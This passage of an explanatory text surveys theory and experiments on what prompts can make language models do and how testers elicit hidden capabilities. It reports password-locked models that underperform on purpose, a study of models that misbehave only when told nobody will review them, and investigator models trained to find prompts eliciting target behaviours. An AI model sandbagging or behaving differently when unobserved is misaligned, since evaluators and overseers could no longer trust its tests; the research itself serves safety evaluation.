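The definition of reachability needs a rule for choosing tokens. The formula that turns scores into probabilities never gives a token zero probability, so under plain random sampling every text is possible after every prompt, though most are extremely unlikely. The earlier paper *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) concluded that a well-trained chatbot can reach any meaning, "albeit with small probability". It treats a meaning as a class of equivalent sentences and defines "well trained" by idealised conditions. Bhargava and colleagues allow gibberish and always take the highest-scoring token, so an output counts as reachable only if some prompt makes each of its tokens score highest in turn.

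The experiment tested three models with short passages from Wikipedia. Each passage had a chosen target token, and a search looked for a prompt of up to ten tokens that would make the model output that token next. The table shows how often the search succeeded.

| Target token | Falcon 7B | Llama 7B | Falcon 40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token that came next in Wikipedia | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
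| One of the model's own 75 likeliest tokens | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| A token drawn at random from the vocabulary | 46.4% | not tested | not tested |

The first row is less impressive than it looks, because the model often already ranks the real next token highly. The last row is more surprising, because nearly all of the roughly 65,000 tokens in Falcon's vocabulary would be absurd continuations of a given passage, yet the search could make almost half of its random targets the likeliest. Prompts of four tokens or fewer moved some tokens from the very bottom of the ranking to first place. Among the targets that the search reached, the starting rank was almost unrelated to the length of prompt needed. A token's very low probability under one prompt is therefore a poor guide to whether another short prompt could produce it.

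For prompts of up to three tokens, the search tried every token in the vocabulary, kept the one that raised the target's probability most, and then looked for another to put in front of it. For longer prompts, it started from random tokens and used the network's gradients to estimate which swaps would help. Such a search can miss a prompt that works, so the percentages are minimums, and some of the other 54% of random targets may also be reachable.

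To show that an output is out of reach, one needs a proof, and Bhargava and colleagues supply one for a single attention layer. The output of such a layer at each position is a weighted average of contributions from the prompt and from the fixed text. Each prompt token can contribute only so much, because the weights are fixed and its vector has a maximum length. Let D be the size of the part of the fixed text's contribution that points away from the target. No prompt of k tokens can produce the target if

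D > k × γ

where γ depends on the layer's weights and the fixed text. Doubling the length of the prompt doubles the deviation that it might be able to correct. But a real model has many layers with other operations between them, and the theorem doesn't extend to the whole stack.

The task in the experiments was also easier than the owner's, because each prompt had to work for only one passage and one target. She needs a single prompt that gives the right reply to every customer. The theorems about computing functions concern this harder task, in which one prompt must work for all inputs.

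### A transformer that runs programs

A function is computable if some program could work out its value for every input, given unlimited time and memory. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* that prompting is Turing-complete, meaning that there is one transformer (the type of network behind nearly all language models) that can compute any computable function with the right prompt. The prompt depends on the function but not on the input.

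The proof invents a tiny programming language. A program works on two endless tapes of 0s and 1s, and its instructions can move along a tape, write a symbol, jump to another instruction if the current symbol is 0 or 1, or stop. In ordinary words, a program that flips one symbol on tape A would be:

```
0: if A shows 1, go to 3
1: write 1 on A
2: stop
3: write 0 on A
4: stop
```

The prompt encodes a program like this, followed by the input. The transformer's weights act as an interpreter. The transformer writes down each step and uses this record to work out what is on the tapes and which instruction comes next. If the input is 1, it jumps to instruction 3, writes 0 and stops. The written steps are essential. Qiu and colleagues cite an earlier proof that transformers which must answer immediately can't even determine whether a string contains an odd number of 1s.

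Here a prompt is literally a program, but only because Qiu and colleagues designed the weights to run it. They also assume exact arithmetic and attention that puts all its weight on the highest-scoring position. Trained models round their numbers and spread their attention across positions, and their small errors could accumulate over a long program, as they do over a long list of instructions. The theorem shows that a transformer can in principle be a universal machine, but not that training ever produces one.

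### Soft prompts that approximate any function

Another group of theorems concerns functions from numbers to numbers. A network is a universal approximator under prompting if, for every continuous function f and every tolerance ε, there is a prompt p such that

|N(p, x) − f(x)| < ε

for every input x in a bounded region, where N(p, x) is the network's output.

Petrov and colleagues proved a result of this kind for prefixes, freely chosen vectors placed at the front of the network's attention layers. According to Abbasi and Hooshmand's survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025), one attention head is enough, but the number of layers has to grow in proportion to the length of the input. The survey adds that the proof doesn't establish that training could find the prefixes. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) reaches universal approximation with short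 prompts, using an eight-layer transformer whose first layer contains a specially designed mathematical function.

In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (August 2026), Hsu and Lai object that earlier theorems of this kind depend on particular weights, which training might never find or even approach. They prove that a network with one attention layer and random weights can, without any training, approximate any function in a broad class of reasonably smooth functions when given a suitable soft prompt.

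The proof uses an old statistical method for estimating a function from examples. To estimate f(x), the method averages the known values, giving more weight to examples near x. The weight of an example at xᵢ is exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / 2h²), where h sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Suppose f(1) = 10, f(2) = 20 and h = 0.5. At x = 1.2 the weights are 0.92 and 0.28, so the estimate is (0.92 × 10 + 0.28 × 20) / (0.92 + 0.28), or about 12.3.

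Attention also computes a weighted average with exponential weights. Hsu and Lai therefore store one example in each vector of the soft prompt. For an input of m numbers, each vector has to satisfy m + 2 linear equations, which give it the right weight for every x and the right value. The equations have a solution if certain rows of the network's weights are linearly independent, and random weights meet this condition with probability 1. The input also attends to itself, which would distort the average, so the construction raises the scores of the prompt's vectors until the distortion is negligible.

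High accuracy can require a long prompt. For the smoothest functions that the theorem covers, the squared error shrinks roughly as n^(−2/(2+d)), where n is the number of vectors in the prompt and d is the number of dimensions in which the inputs vary. Cutting the squared error to a quarter takes about 8 times as many vectors with one dimension and about 4,000 times as many with ten. The numbers in the vectors also have to get larger as the prompt gets longer.

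The network in this theorem is random, so the prompt can't be eliciting an ability learned in training. All the information about f is in the prompt, and the network only averages it. Finding a soft prompt that makes a model do a task is therefore weak evidence that the model had learned the task, unless the prompt is too small to contain the answers.

### Which networks can produce every output

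A function is surjective if every possible output comes from at least one input. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) ask in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* which parts of modern networks have this property. They call a part "almost always" surjective if randomly drawn weights make it surjective with probability 1.

| Part of a network | Can it produce every output? |
|---|---|
| A plain two-layer network | Not for many settings of the weights |
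| Standard attention alone | Not for many settings of the weights |
| Retention, a simplified form of attention | Almost always |
| Any continuous part with a normalised input and a residual connection | Always |

One common type of plain two-layer network replaces negative numbers with zero between its layers. It can fail because, if the second layer's weights are all positive, the output can never drop below a certain value. Standard attention can fail because, with some weights, a vector gets less and less attention as it grows, which limits its effect on the output.

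Modern transformers wrap these parts in two further operations. Normalisation rescales the input to a standard size before the part receives it, and a residual connection then adds the original input to the result. If f is the part and LN the normalisation, the whole layer computes

g(x) = x + f(LN(x))

LN(x) has a limited size, so f(LN(x)) does too, while x can be anything. Suppose x is a single number, f(LN(x)) always lies between −3 and 3, and we want the output x + f(LN(x)) to equal 10. The output is at most 10 at x = 7 and at least 10 at x = 13. Since it changes continuously, it must equal 10 for some x from 7 to 13.

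For vectors, Jiang and Haghtalab use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which a continuous function from a ball into itself maps at least one point to itself. To get the output y, we need an x that equals y − f(LN(x)). The right-hand side stays within a fixed distance of y, so as a function of x it maps a large enough ball into itself, and a fixed point is the input we want. A stack of surjective layers is also surjective, so for any sequence of output vectors there is a sequence of input vectors that produces it.

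Jiang and Haghtalab searched for input vectors that would make GPT-2 produce 45 chosen texts: 20 sentences from *New York Times* articles published in 2025, six years after the model's release, and 25 strings of random words. For each position in turn, they adjusted the input vector until GPT-2's output at that position decoded to the right word. They succeeded with all 45 texts. GPT-2 received a new, freely chosen vector for every word it produced, so the input could encode the whole text. When people cite a sentence a model produced as evidence that the sentence was in its training data, the strength of that evidence therefore depends on what input the model received.

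Nobody could type these inputs, because each of GPT-2's about 50,000 tokens corresponds to a single point in a continuous space with hundreds of dimensions, and the vector that solves the equation will almost never be one of those points. Rounding it to the nearest token gives a different input and usually a different output.

The result also fails once the model continues from its own output. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that a whole transformer can move the vector at any position by at most a fixed distance C. If the first output vector becomes the next input, the second output must lie within C of the first, so no prompt can produce two outputs that are further apart. This doesn't rule out any particular sentence, because a language model converts each output into a token before it continues. But it does mean that surjectivity doesn't show that the right prompt will make a chatbot write any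 given text.

### Why text prompts run out

Bhargava and colleagues' targets were single tokens, so there were vastly more possible prompts than targets. With longer outputs, the possible targets can outnumber the prompts. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰, or about 2¹⁵⁶, ten-token prompts, while a list of 200 yes-or-no questions has 2²⁰⁰ possible sets of answers. A model that always takes the highest-scoring token gives one set of answers per prompt, so ten-token prompts can produce at most about one in 16 trillion of those sets. Prompts would need at least 13 tokens for there to be one for every set.

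This holds for every model, however good. But nearly all of the missing sets of answers look random, and nobody would want them. "Say yes if the review is positive" specifies a useful set in a few words because training has taught the model to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Training largely determines which tasks have short prompts. A short prompt may reproduce the shop owner's decisions in 200 past cases if she followed a consistent policy, but if she decided by mood, the prompt will have to list many of those decisions.

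Soft prompts can hold far more information than ordinary prompts of the same length. One vector of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, holds 65,536 bits, about as many as 4,200 ordinary tokens.

Yu, Liu and colleagues used the counting argument in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (September 2026) to show that short prompts can't produce every long answer to a question. They also proved limits that come from how attention works. Attention scores in a given network have a maximum, which limits how strongly one token can outweigh another, so each token's share of the attention shrinks towards zero as the text gets longer.

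This means that a short prompt's influence fades over a long answer. Yu and colleagues measure performance by loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct tokens higher probabilities. If the prompt grows more slowly than the answer, its effect on the average loss per token becomes negligible once the answer is long enough.

The theorem is consistent with a short prompt setting the course of a long text. "Write a novel in French" can affect 100,000 words, but the loss for each token is calculated given the correct earlier part of the answer. By page 200, the previous 199 pages are enough to keep the model writing in French, and the prompt adds hardly anything. However, a short prompt can't make a long answer natural for the model if it would otherwise be implausible throughout.

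Very long prompts have the opposite problem. If the prompt is long enough compared with the question and answer, the model gives nearly the same probabilities for all questions that have the same length and end in the same token. Yu and colleagues call this the "prompt dominating answer phenomenon". If N such questions all have different answers, the model can do hardly any better than split its probability equally among the N answers.

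If attention were spread evenly, a 20-token question after a 100,000-token prompt would get only 0.02% of it. Trained models can concentrate much more attention on the tokens that matter. By the theorem, every network has some length beyond which the prompt overwhelms the question, but that length could be a thousand tokens or a trillion. The theorem is therefore no evidence that the long prompts people use today have this problem.

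Prompts can avoid both problems if their length is proportional to the answer's, but Yu and colleagues prove this only for some networks and tasks. They advise people to keep the two lengths in proportion. This advice is doubtful for the shop, where a one-word answer may depend on a policy that takes a page to explain.

Their most general result is that no transformer with fixed weights can be prompted to do every task. Even if the prompt can grow as any fixed power of the answer's length, there are sets of questions for which no transformer can give every possible set of answers with a low loss. The proof uses two questions whose outputs become more alike as the prompt gets longer. The result holds only if answers can be of any length. Yu and colleagues show that if answer length is limited, someone who knows the questions in advance can build a transformer that has a prompt for every set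 of answers.

This seems to contradict Qiu and colleagues' universal machine. Yu and colleagues say the results don't conflict because that transformer is specially constructed, but this can't be the whole explanation, since their own theorem covers transformers with any weights. The two proofs also make different assumptions. Qiu and colleagues' transformer can put all its attention on one token however long the text gets, and it can write out its working before it answers. Yu and colleagues allow neither. Real models can write out their working but can't keep all their attention on one token as the text grows, so neither theorem describes them exactly.

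### From an existence proof to a usable prompt

Even if a suitable prompt exists, it may be very hard to find. Yu and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any prompt within a length limit gives a particular transformer a low enough loss on a particular set of questions and answers. Checking a proposed prompt is quick, because it only requires running the model. But a fast method for deciding in every case whether such a prompt exists would also give fast methods for thousands of other hard problems, and most computer scientists expect that there is none.

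The proof starts from the standard puzzle of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every condition in a long list, where a typical condition is "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Yu and colleagues show how to turn any such puzzle into a transformer and a task for which a suitable prompt exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Deciding whether such a prompt exists remains NP-complete even when the task is a single question with a single answer.

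NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, which here are transformers built to encode puzzles. Trained models may usually be easier. For the two models with 7 billion parameters, Bhargava and colleagues' gradient search took about two minutes per attempt on one graphics processor and often succeeded. Prompt optimisers also find useful improvements, though they can't guarantee that no better prompt exists. The theorem rules out an efficient procedure that works in every case, so the shop's owner can't always rely on software to determine whether she can stop looking.

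None of these theorems requires the prompt to make sense to a person. Bhargava and colleagues' search chose tokens only for their effect on the target's probability, and a soft prompt can't be written as text. Such a prompt might work, but nobody could edit it by hand when the shop's policy changed. The view that prompting is communication hardly applies to prompts like these, because they don't explain anything to anyone.

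A prompt that works on known cases may also fail on new ones. Yu and colleagues calculate how many examples are enough to guarantee that a prompt's success rate on them is close to its success rate in general. With N examples, prompts of up to L tokens and a vocabulary of T tokens, the gap is at most

[ √(8L ln(T + 1)) + √(0.5 ln(1/δ)) ] / √N

with probability 1 − δ. For a 100-token prompt, a vocabulary of 50,000 and 95% confidence, keeping the gap below 10 percentage points takes nearly 890,000 examples. The number is so high because the guarantee covers every prompt of that length at once, including any that happen to fit the examples by luck. If the owner writes her prompt first and then tests it on cases she didn't use in writing it, a few hundred are enough for a similar guarantee. Yu and colleagues also show that the danger is real for long prompts, by constructing a transformer and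 a task for which some prompt succeeds on all the examples and fails on almost everything else.

Making a token the most likely one doesn't make it a reliable output either. The top token may have a probability of only 10%, and a model that samples at random will then usually choose a different one. The prompt may also stop working when the text around it changes. *Controllable AI* (2026) therefore uses a stricter definition, which counts an output as reachable only if it can be reached from a large share of starting contexts, such as 90%.

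The paper describes a test in which the model Gemma 3 4B had to write with a chosen degree of formality. After five turns of corrections without examples, most of the range of formality was still certified as unreachable. *GenCtrl* (2026), which provides statistical methods for estimating sets of reachable outputs, similarly finds that current language and image models are "seldom controllable on simple tasks".

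These results are compatible with Bhargava and colleagues' high success rates. Their search could use any string of tokens and tailor it to one passage, whereas the formality test allowed only certain kinds of message and required the messages to work from most starting points. The certificate of unreachability applies only to those kinds. A prompt with worked examples, or a string of gibberish, might have produced a degree of formality that plain corrections couldn't.

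## Finding out what a model is able to do

People find out what a trained model can do by trying prompts, because they can rarely prove that no prompt will work. If one prompt reliably gets good French translations, the model can translate French, but a hundred prompts that get bad translations don't show that it can't, since another prompt might work.

### Exhibiting and possessing an ability

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses to a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some "reasonable" prompt would lead it to do so, meaning a prompt that doesn't itself supply the capability. The paper's example is translating single French words into English. A prompt that asks the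 model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French-English dictionary isn't. A capability is hidden from a tester who doesn't know a suitable prompt for it, even if someone else uses it every day.

The definition would be useless without the word "reasonable". Qiu and colleagues' universal transformer would count as having every computable ability, because its prompt can contain the whole program. Bhargava and colleagues' search made absurd tokens the most likely continuation of a passage, but they gave the search its target token in advance, so its success is not evidence about the model's knowledge.

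The translation example is clear because a prompt that asks for a professional translator contains far less information than one that supplies a dictionary. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most 15.6 bits of information, so a ten-token request carries at most 156 bits. A dictionary with a one-token translation for each of 20,000 words could need about 312,000 bits. If the short request gets good translations of all those words, the model must have learned them in training.

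Many prompts fall somewhere in between. Suppose a model can't multiply four-digit numbers unless the prompt explains long multiplication. The prompt supplies the method, and the model works out the single-digit products and keeps track of the carrying. Whether the model "can multiply" then depends partly on the definition, so reporting what the prompt contained is more informative. The purpose of the test matters too. If the concern is misuse and the method is on a public website, a tester who rules it out as unreasonable will underestimate the danger, because a malicious user can paste it in. Greenblatt and colleagues also note that their definition excludes abilities that easy fine-tuning would bring out, which matter when outsiders can train the model.

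### From a plain request to tools

A weak test can make an able model look incapable. The elicitation gap is the difference between how well a model does on a test and how well it would do with better methods. When Reynolds and McDonell tested GPT-3 on translation with no examples in the prompt, changing only the prompt's format raised its score by 14.6 points. A tester who used only OpenAI's format would have underrated the model by at least that much. The gap could be larger, because nobody knows what the best prompt would have scored.

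Examples in a prompt teach the model when they contain what is being tested. Twenty French words with translations mostly identify the task, but if the same words are in the test, the model can copy the answers from the prompt. A tester can prevent this by using different words in the test. With an invented rule, such as swapped labels, the examples always teach, because they have to supply the rule.

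Repeated sampling finds abilities that a model shows only occasionally. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds at a task 2% of the time has a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, and an 87% chance in 100. Repeated sampling doesn't train the model, but some successes may be luck. Ten random guesses at a question with four options will include the right answer 94% of the time. Repeated sampling gives stronger evidence of ability on tasks such as writing a program, where a random guess would almost never work and software can recognise a success. Even 300 failures in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of almost 1%. At that rate, a model used for the task a million times would succeed nearly 10,000 times.

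More thinking time lets a model make better use of the information it has, but doesn't give it any new facts. *LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026) builds a theory on this distinction. For example, if someone tosses two coins, tells a model how the first one landed, and asks whether they match, the model will be right half the time on average, however long it reasons. If it can look at the second coin, it can be right every time.

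Tools can therefore change what a system is able to do as well as reveal it. A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it, for example, run a program, read the error message and try again. The shop's assistant calculates return dates correctly only because it calls `can_return`, so this ability belongs to the model and the function together. Testing them together shows the owner how the assistant will perform in her shop, but the result is misleading if she wants to know what the model could do alone, especially if the scaffold's author worked out the hard steps and wrote them into the software.

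Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) illustrate in *Frontier Lag* how such choices can compound on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software faults. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 80.8% of the problems at its highest thinking setting. They estimate that nine downgrades, including less reasoning, a simpler scaffold and no tools, would together lower the score to 9.9%. Even if each of nine downgrades preserved 90% of the score, only 39% of the original score would remain.

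But the drop from 80.8% to 9.9% isn't the elicitation gap of a single model. Only three of the nine downgrades rest on direct measurements, and each of those also replaced the model with an older one. The "scaffold" step, which almost halves the score, also replaces Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gringras and Salahshoor estimated the other six downgrades from the closest published comparisons. They present the example as an illustration, and few other benchmarks have enough published results for even an illustration like this. The 12 points that the optimiser GEPA added to GPT-4.1 Mini's average are a cleaner measure, since only the prompts changed.

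### Models with a password

Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that testers have failed to elicit by prompting. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so it is hard to tell afterwards whether the model already had those abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by building password-locked models, in which they deliberately hid known abilities.

Most of these models had 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained each one to give a strong model's answers when the problem came between two copies of the password, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" They trained it to imitate a much weaker model when the password was missing or wrong, such as "Swordfish are the best fish". They then tried to recover the strong performance without the password. The table shows the results of fine-tuning the locked models on good demonstrations.

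| Task | Demonstrations needed | Ability recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | Often one | Nearly all |
| Solving competition mathematics problems | Often one | Nearly all |
| Explaining why a program is wrong | A few | Only part |
| Multiple-choice questions from MMLU | A few hundred | Nearly all |

On the first three tasks, 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. The researchers suggest that MMLU needed more demonstrations because a single-letter answer is less informative than a whole solution and easier to memorise.

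Training on problems from one branch of mathematics also restored performance on the others, even when each branch had its own password. In a variation without a password, the model learned to solve problems well in English and badly in Spanish with a different notation. Training on a few good Spanish solutions restored its performance in Spanish.

Recovery depended on the quality of the demonstrations. When these came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often fell far short of their performance with the password, however many demonstrations they received. This matters for safety tests because developers may have no demonstrations as good as the model's best output. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

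For explaining faulty programs, good reference explanations weren't enough either, probably because the model couldn't imitate them well. The model recovered nearly all of its ability when the demonstrations came from the strong model it had learned to imitate when given the password. So demonstrations have to suit the model as well as be correct.

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where testers can recognise a good answer but can't write one. In one method, the locked model produced 640 answers, the researchers trained it on the best 64, and they repeated this 50 times. This method recovered most of the model's ability to write programs and explain faults. It did much worse in mathematics when the locked model was imitating Pythia 1B, which is so bad at mathematics that there were few correct answers to reward. When the locked model had learned to produce random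 tokens, there were no good answers to reward.

The researchers had just trained the strong behaviour into the locked models, so it may have been easier to elicit than an ability that nobody has ever drawn out. On a toy task with much smaller networks, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked afterwards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that a model that underperforms deliberately, because of its own goals or reasoning, may also be harder to unlock than one with a password.

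### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

The password experiments are weak evidence of how well clever prompts would have worked, because Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to protect their models against such prompts. They do show that training can work when an example in the prompt does not. Each MMLU prompt contained a correctly answered question, but without the password the locked model still answered badly until training on a few hundred examples restored its performance.

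Other prompting methods have partly worked on locked models. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes writing the opening words of the model's reply and letting it continue, which recovers part of the hidden ability without demonstrations or training. For extra protection, one of the models was trained so that its internal representations, as well as its answers, differed when the password was missing.

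*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) compares prompting and finetuning more directly, using hidden behaviours, which are easier to plant than abilities. The researchers built five models that each misbehaved only when the system prompt suggested that nobody would review the reply. One, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Ten prompting attacks couldn't distinguish these models from five well-behaved controls. The researchers then trained all ten models on blatant examples of the misbehaviour, changing only 5% of the parameters. Each model with a hidden behaviour picked up the misbehaviour faster than its paired control.

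When Kane and colleagues trained too many of the parameters, the controls learned the behaviour too, so the difference between the models disappeared. Success after unrestricted training is therefore poor evidence that a model already had the ability, and the amount of training it needed is more informative.

### Measuring how much the training taught

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this idea into a measure. Before the model trains on each example, it predicts the answer. If it gives the right answer a probability of p, that answer costs −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at a probability of one half and 5 bits at 1 in 32. Let ℓᵢ be the cost of the i-th answer when the model first meets it, and L the average cost of answers to fresh questions once training is over. The excess description length is

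EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L)

EDL measures how much the model has learned from the training data that also helps it answer new questions. If the training answers are random, EDL is about zero, however many of them the model memorises.

Two hypothetical models both start at 5 bits per answer and finish at 0.2 after 1,000 examples, so their scores before and after training are identical. Model A drops to 0.2 after the first example, so its EDL is 4.8 bits. Model B improves steadily and averages 2.6 bits over the 1,000 examples, so its EDL is about 2,400 bits. Model A almost certainly had the ability already and only needed to identify the task, while model B learned a good deal from the examples.

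*Bits That Count*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and sometimes takes only one example. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, from 2025, finds that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. Recovering 95% of that improvement takes thousands or tens of thousands of parameters, which is still a tiny share of a model with billions.

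The same counting helps explain the MMLU result. A choice between four options carries at most 2 bits, so 300 training answers carry at most 600 bits. That is far too little to teach a model the law, medicine and history that the test covers, so the training must mostly have brought out knowledge the model already had.

A rapid early gain can be misleading, however, because the model may only be learning the expected format. It could reasonably answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4" or "A simple addition problem", and one example shows which kind of answer the tester wants. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. EDL also depends on the training procedure, and no number of bits cleanly separates eliciting from teaching.

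### What published tests leave out

Readers of a published test need to know which model the researchers used and how hard they tried to get good results from it. In their main study, Gringras and Salahshoor examined 18,574 papers, mostly from January 2022 to April 2026, that tested language models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law and education. A language model extracted the details, and two people labelled a sample to check its accuracy.

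The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score and puts GPT-5 at 150. On this index, the best model tested in the median paper was 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time of the test, a larger gap than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap between the best tested and best available models grew by about four points a year.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave the date of testing, so the researchers assumed that the rest did their testing 180 days before publication. Assuming a year instead lowered the median gap to 3.8 points, and assuming no delay raised it to 14.8. The median was 3.5 in the 746 papers that gave a usable date and tested a model with a score. Those papers may be more careful in other ways too, but their lower median suggests that the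 overall median of 10.45 could be a considerable overestimate. Many papers also named the model only as "ChatGPT", which the main analysis counted as GPT-3.5. Allowing for the date of those papers lowered the overall median to 9.0.

Reporting was poor whichever gap is right. Of 1,044 abstracts about models that could reason before answering, 2.2% reported whether reasoning was switched on. Full papers are a fairer test because they have more room for detail, but only 21.2% of them reported it. Among full papers on models that could use tools, 5.6% reported whether the models had any. The researchers estimate that 52.5% of all the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general, and the odds of this rose by 23% with each year of publication.

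The papers' conclusions may still be right, since Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the tests with better models or settings. They also found no clear difference between the models in papers with negative conclusions and those in papers with positive ones, so the audit doesn't support the suspicion that pessimistic findings come mainly from tests of old models.

VERSIO-AI is a proposed 13-item checklist for papers that measure what a model can do. It covers the exact model version, how and when the researchers used it, why they chose it, and what they compared it with. It also covers reasoning, tools, scaffolding, prompts, sampling settings, the number of runs, and whether the conclusion matches the evidence. Three items are essential: the exact version, the kind of capability the paper claims to measure (such as that of the best models available), and whether reasoning was on.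 Reporting these three would add about two sentences to a typical paper.

The checklist would make it easier to tell what caused a failure. But a researcher could complete every item and still have used a bad prompt. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge the same limitation in the reporting measures in their audit.

### Evidence that a model can't do something

The strongest reason to say that a model can't do something is that it lacks information it needs, such as the shop's unstated policy on gifts. Most claims of inability are about skill, though, and need an argument that the testers tried hard enough.

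Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out what such an argument would involve. For tests that use prompts, the argument starts with a model trained to help with any request, so that refusals don't hide what it can do. The testers list other reasons it might perform below its ability, such as imitating how a person would do the task when a less human approach would work better. They have to show that training has removed most of these habits and that any that remain are unlikely to affect the result.

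Testers who use fine-tuning have to show that whatever holds the model back in the test also holds it back on the training tasks, and that training penalises and removes it. This is hard with only a few tasks. If a developer has ten and uses five for training, the model's difficulty with one of the other five may never have come up in training. Training may also fail to correct a weakness if the people who write the demonstrations or grade the answers are less skilled than the model. AI agents on one research benchmark checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so training them to copy the experts might have made them worse.

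When the concern is what people could get a model to do, the testers' skill and effort matter as much as the method. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors who try to misuse a model. They are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists they stand in for. If they fail, it is reasonable to expect the terrorists to fail too, as long as both have the same access to the model. If the model's weights are public, the contractors can't stand in for everyone who might work on it, since that could include the whole research community, using methods that don't exist yet. A company that keeps its weights secure can repeat the test when better methods appear and withdraw the model if the result changes.

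## Finding out which behaviours a model can be led to

A model that can do something may never do it. The shop's assistant can write "We'll refund you in full, no receipt needed", but the owner wants to know whether it will write that to a customer.

### Three questions about one behaviour

The owner could ask whether any prompt gets the assistant to make this promise, whether an ordinary customer would write such a prompt, or how often the assistant makes the promise when nobody is trying to get one. That last measure is the assistant's propensity to make the promise. *PropensityBench*, a safety test, distinguishes what a model can do from what it would do, and criticises current safety tests for measuring mainly ability.

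The existence of a prompt that produces the behaviour is the least informative of the three. If a customer writes "Repeat after me: we'll refund you in full", most models will do so, but this shows only that they repeat text on request.

As with abilities, the conclusion depends on how much the prompt supplied. If a customer mentions only the lamp and her aunt, and the assistant promises a full refund, the promise came from the model. If she dictates the promise and the assistant repeats it, the model was only following her instruction. That obedience can also be a fault, since the owner doesn't want customers setting the refund policy, but it needs a different fix from a habit of making generous promises. Many cases fall in between, such as when a customer insists that another member of staff has already agreed to the refund.

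### Training a model to find the prompts

People can't try enough prompts by hand to find most unexpected behaviour. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained investigator models to search for such prompts. An investigator receives a description of a behaviour, or an exact text, and writes a prompt meant to make another model, the target, produce it.

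Running a model forwards, from prompt to response, is much easier than finding a prompt that produces a given response. In the simplest version of the experiment, the researchers therefore had Llama 3.1 8B continue passages from web pages, and collected a million pairs of prompt and response. They then fine-tuned a second copy of Llama on the reversed pairs to guess the prompt from the response. Its guesses were usually on the right topic but often failed to produce the exact response.

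Next, the investigator wrote several prompts for each target response, and the researchers computed how likely the target model was to give that response after each one. They trained the investigator to favour the prompts that made the response more likely. Some investigators then learned the uninteresting solution of telling the target model what to say. To get the phrase "most inexhaustible source of magic", they wrote "repeat after me" followed by the phrase.

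To encourage variety, the researchers trained further investigators with a different reward:

reward = log p(response | prompt) − λ log q(prompt | response)

Here p is the target model's probability, q is the probability that earlier investigators would have written the same prompt, and λ sets how much novelty counts. If earlier investigators would hardly ever write a prompt, log q is a large negative number, so subtracting it raises the reward. Later investigators found prompts such as "Famous quote from JK. Rowling: Words are our", which leads into the phrase without containing it.

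For behaviours described in words, one model wrote a response that fitted the description, and an investigator then looked for a prompt that would produce it. A judge model checked the result. The researchers tried this on 3,600 descriptions of common misconceptions, such as the belief that red makes bulls angry. Choosing from 25 prompts for each, they got Llama 3.1 8B to support the misconception 85% of the time, and 93% when they pooled 75 prompts from three investigators. They also succeeded with 81% of descriptions of disordered behaviour from a psychiatric manual, such as suppressing unwanted thoughts through repetitive actions. Most of this success didn't depend on the rewards, because investigators that had only learned to guess prompts already reached 82% on the misconceptions and 76% on the disordered behaviours.

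Two of the examples show why these successes shouldn't all be read the same way. In response to a question about the visual and auditory cues matadors use to provoke the bull, Llama wrote that the colour of the cape helps to stimulate the bull's instinct to attack. The prompt didn't mention red, so the mistake was the model's own. Another prompt was a breathless first-person account of being bitten by a vampire, and Llama wrote that an enzyme in the vampire's saliva was changing the user's DNA. That looks more like joining in a story than making a factual mistake. The judge and the target were both Llama 3.1 8B, which is another reason not to read 85% as a rate of factual error.

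### From rare replies to ordinary-looking prompts

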